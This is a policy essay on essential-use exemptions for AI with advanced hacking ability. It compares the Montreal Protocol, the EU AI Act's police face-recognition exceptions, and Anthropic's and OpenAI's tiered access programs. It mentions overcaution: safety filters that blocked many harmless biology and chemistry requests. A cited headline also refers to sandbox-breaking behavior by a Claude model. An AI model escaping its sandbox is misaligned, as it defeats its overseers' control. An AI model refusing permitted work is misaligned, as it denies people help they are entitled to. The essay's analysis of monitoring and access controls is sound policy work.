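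## Essential-use exemptions for AI

A law that restricted AI systems able to break into computer networks would also affect the people who defend those networks. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, and they often have to exploit a flaw to prove that it is worth fixing. An essential-use exemption could let some of them keep using the restricted systems. If lawmakers adapted the Montreal Protocol's two conditions, an exemption would need:

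- a restricted capability, defined clearly enough that applicants know they need permission
- a named use, such as testing one hospital's network, because permission for "cybersecurity" would cover almost anything
- proof that people's health or safety depends on the use, or that society needs it to function
- proof that nothing weaker will do, whether that is an older model, the same model with its safeguards on, or skilled people working without it
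- an expiry date
- a reviewer who doesn't profit from the decision

Exemptions for AI would have to expire much sooner than those for most chemicals, because the alternatives improve so quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would match its best hacking model within 6 to 12 months. Even if only one model is suitable when an applicant seeks an exemption, others may be suitable by the next year.

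### Police face recognition in the EU

The closest legal example is in the EU AI Act, which bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. This usually means comparing the faces in live camera footage with a list of people the police are looking for. As Verfassungsblog explains, the ban has three exceptions: searching for victims of certain crimes, such as human trafficking; preventing a threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding or identifying someone suspected of a serious offence. The last exception covers only 16 kinds of offence, and only where the maximum sentence is at least four years. The offences listed in the law, as reproduced by SpringLex, include rape, armed robbery and sabotage.

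Under Article 5, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the police must first assess how the system would affect fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They then need permission from a court or an independent authority. The European Commission's *Recital 35* requires "express and specific authorisation" for each use, so a police force can't get one general permit for the year.

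The court must be satisfied, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate. It must also limit the search to the time, area and people strictly necessary. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results, according to the text on Prighter's site. The police must also notify two national regulators of each use. These regulators report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes the combined figures.

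For example, police looking for a kidnapped child might get permission to search for her face at three railway stations for two days. They couldn't leave the system running afterwards to catch thieves. Biometric Update reports that the Commission's non-binding guidelines rule out using the technology to identify a shoplifter or to search broadly without a specific target.

These exceptions include nearly everything on the list above. The search for alternatives is the weakest match. Under EU law, a measure is not strictly necessary if a less intrusive one would work as well, but the Act doesn't require anyone to compare specific alternatives the way the Montreal Protocol's expert panel does.

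Each government decides whether to allow the exceptions, and several have moved to do so. Sweden's parliament approved all three aims in May 2026, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* gave 1 July as the expected start date. In Germany, the Bundestag backed similar powers for the federal police, but too few members were present to make the vote final, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*. These votes show that governments want the exceptions. How often courts refuse or narrow a request would be a better test of the safeguards than whether a law passes.

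In 2025 Hungary went beyond the permitted aims by extending police face recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march. *Legal analysis*, from the digital rights network EDRi, argues that this violates the EU ban. The ban covers only matching done without significant delay. The Act counts short delays as real-time, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. But they can search recorded footage days later under milder rules, which leaves some room to avoid the threshold.

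The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the exceptions narrow, while Verfassungsblog calls them vague and likely to cause problems when applied. Both descriptions are partly right, because the list of aims is short but a court still has to judge questions such as whether a threat is serious enough.

### Restricted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies already restrict access to advanced hacking ability, though no law requires them to judge each use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work. Fortune (2026) reported that these organizations included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Within two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

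In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare. It chose organizations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is close to the first Montreal condition, although Anthropic applied it to organizations rather than particular uses.

Anthropic then began selling one underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable, and if they detect a risky one, an older model answers instead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2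 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Users who often asked for high-risk help had to verify their identity to keep getting it, and OpenAI sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the company also delayed the full access that would have let software developers automate the model at scale.

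In April OpenAI announced plans to expand the program, now called Daybreak, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

The table sets out the current levels of access, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on OpenAI's guide to Daybreak.

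| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity, account security, description of the work |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Credentials or past work, background checks, stricter security |
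| Anthropic: Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Review with the US government, evidence that Red Team access is not enough |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models | Identity, plus a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, models specialized for hacking | Stronger verification, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

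### How company access differs from essential use

Under these programs, the seller usually decides who needs the product. This has advantages, because Anthropic and OpenAI know their models well and can decide quickly. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. By comparison, methyl bromide exemptions took up to three years.

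The companies that decide who gets access also have a financial interest in the decision. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that selective access lets the companies limit dangerous capabilities while making money from them. It reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Applicants who fail have little recourse. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, its support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days.

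The companies mostly request evidence about the applicant's identity and reputation. A testing firm can support an application for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. Neither shows that the firm's next job requires an advanced model. Both companies ask about the intended use, but only Anthropic's Specialized level requires applicants to list what they can't do with less access, a requirement that resembles the second Montreal condition. That level also involves a reviewer other than the seller.

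A tonne of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer whoever releases it, but the danger from a hacking model depends heavily on who is using it. An AI exemption would therefore need an identity check as well as the two Montreal conditions. Both are necessary because a trustworthy applicant may not need the capability, and one that does need it may be unable to keep it secure.

Neither company's guide gives an expiry date for approvals. Both companies can withdraw access. OpenAI required existing individual users to add a physical security key by October 2026 to keep their access, but they didn't have to show again that they needed the model. In October Anthropic said that Glasswing members would move to the Specialized level without new approval for current models.

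A government can overrule a seller's decision about who gets access. In mid-June the Trump administration imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Fortune (2026) reports that the company restored Fable about two weeks later, after working with the government. The episode shows how fast a state can restrict a capability. The suspension also affected defenders, which is why exemptions need to be ready before a restriction is imposed.

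### Three applicants

Suppose a law restricts AI with advanced hacking ability, including Mythos 5.2. A hospital security team, a penetration-testing firm (which breaks into clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses) and an advertising company apply to use the model.

The hospital easily meets the first condition, because an attack on its computers can delay treatment. The second condition is harder to meet. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background. The customer receives a patch or an alert but can't instruct the model to write an attack. If such a product protects the hospital well enough, the hospital doesn't need direct access, and the exemption should go to the product's maker. The hospital might still need direct access to run a test that no product offers,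 such as checking whether an intruder on the visitors' wifi could reach the infusion pumps. In that case, it could request access for five named employees for one month.

The testing firm's need depends on its client. A test for a water company would meet the first condition, while a test for an online game shop probably wouldn't. The regulator should therefore exempt the job, not the firm. For the second condition, the firm has to show that its staff couldn't do the job with a weaker model. One relevant test measured how many of 1,829 published software flaws a model could find again. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the results as 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The difference is

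1,829 × (0.896 − 0.813) ≈ 152 flaws

An attacker may need only one flaw that the testers missed, so this could matter to the water company. But the result doesn't include what the firm's own experts would have found. Having them test part of the system with the weaker model first, and then checking what Mythos adds, would give better evidence. Opus without safeguards might also belong to the restricted class, but the regulator could allow it instead of Mythos if it were enough for the job.

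The advertising company would fail the first condition if it wanted to get past other websites' defenses to collect data. Protecting its own customer database is a more plausible reason, since a leak could harm millions of people. But the company would probably still fail the second condition, because it could review its code with an ordinary model and buy a security product for the rest.

| Applicant and use | Necessary for health, safety or society? | Would something weaker do? | Essential-use decision |
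|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: patches and alerts | Yes | Yes, a product with limited outputs | No direct access |
| Hospital: one-month network test | Yes | Perhaps not | Short exemption for named staff |
| Testing firm: water company | Yes | Depends on the comparison | Exemption for that job if the firm proves the need |
| Testing firm: online game shop | Probably not | No need to decide | Refuse |
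| Advertising company: own database | Doubtful | Probably | Refuse |

Anthropic's program could produce quite different results. The testing firm could qualify for Red Team Access on its credentials. It would need separate approval to serve clients, but that approval would cover a type of service, so the firm wouldn't have to justify the water company and the game shop individually. In October, Anthropic said it might refuse organizations whose main business fell outside defense. But its current guide offers Defense Access to security teams in general, so the advertising company's security staff might get access without showing that an ordinary model was inadequate.

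### A model with many uses

Unlike the CFCs in an inhaler, which do one job, a single AI model can draft a contract, fix a program or plan a cyberattack, so no regulator could list all of its essential uses. But if the law restricts only a dangerous capability, most uses don't need an exemption. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to a weaker model.

Filters that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones make mistakes. At launch, Fable sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, although many were harmless. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, while Anthropic considered the safeguards just as strong. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. A regulator that relied on such filters would need a quick way to correct mistakes.

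Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* would apply a judgment of value much more widely, calling for regulation that separates "valuable and frivolous" uses of AI before the technology becomes as hard to remove from daily life as plastic. It compares putting AI in toothbrushes, as companies now do, to powering them with a four-stroke engine. It also casts doubt on consumers' ability to make the distinction themselves, because almost 65% of Americans don't recognize when they are using AI.

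An essential-use test for all AI would be far too broad. Unnecessary PFAS in a product add to a lasting stock of pollution. AI in a toothbrush may be pointless, but it doesn't make cyberattacks easier. The essay recommends rules based on risk, like the EU's. Its distinction between essential and non-essential uses is more useful once regulators have shown that a capability is dangerous, because they then have to decide which uses justify the danger.

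### Checking how people use their access

An authorized break-in test and a real attack can involve identical requests. They differ in whether the system's owner agreed, which the model usually can't verify. An approved user might also lend their account to someone else or test a system the permission didn't cover.

A closed model runs on computers that the seller controls, so the seller can watch every request, which gives regulators an advantage they lacked with chemicals. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, though it exempts some customers. It also requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target has approved each test. A law could also make the user submit the owner's signed permission and a list of the systems to be tested, so that the seller could block tests of any other system.

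Monitoring still takes a lot of human work because misuse is rare among approved users. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sessions are misuse, and that a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of legitimate sessions. The number of alarms would be

90 + (99,900 × 0.01) ≈ 1,089

and only 90 of them, or about 8%, would be real. If nobody investigates the alarms, the exemption depends almost entirely on the first identity check. Products that return only a patch or an alert reduce this problem, since the customer has much less opportunity for misuse.

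### Copied weights and unforeseen uses

An exemption's expiry date works only if someone can end the user's access, and no one can do that once the user has a copy of the model's weights. Regulators could therefore limit exemptions to models that stay on the seller's computers. They could allow copies in special cases, such as on a secure government network, but should treat those exemptions as permanent.

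A user without access to the weights could still train another model on the restricted model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's safeguards send requests that look like distillation to a weaker model, which slows copying but can't rule it out. If the developer has already published the weights, an exemption can control little.

A test that requires a named use also makes accidental discoveries less likely. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It had not trained them for this, but its Mythos-class models made better predictions than specialized protein models. A researcher who had to prove the need in advance might never have tried. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so the example also supports some restriction.

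Regulators could exempt open-ended research, much as the Montreal Protocol exempts laboratory uses. A university team could receive a fixed amount of computing time without naming every experiment, as long as it worked under supervision and reported its results. The restrictions would still prevent some discoveries, particularly by people outside recognized institutions. They would prevent fewer if the restricted class were narrow and people without an exemption could use a reasonably capable model.

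### Free speech

American courts have sometimes treated software as speech, so restrictions on AI could face constitutional challenges. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption export rules, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. By that reasoning, the government could more easily defend a limit on using a hosted model to break into networks than a ban on publishing research about such use. A restriction on publishing model weights would be harder to defend than the limit on use but easier than the ban on research.

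An essential-use test raises its own constitutional problem because an official would decide whose purpose was important enough, and American courts distrust permit systems that give officials wide discretion over speech. Precise criteria, short deadlines and a right to appeal to a court would make the test easier to defend. Company programs mostly avoid this problem because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private sellers. For the same reason, a security researcher whom OpenAI turns down generally has no constitutional right to challenge the decision.
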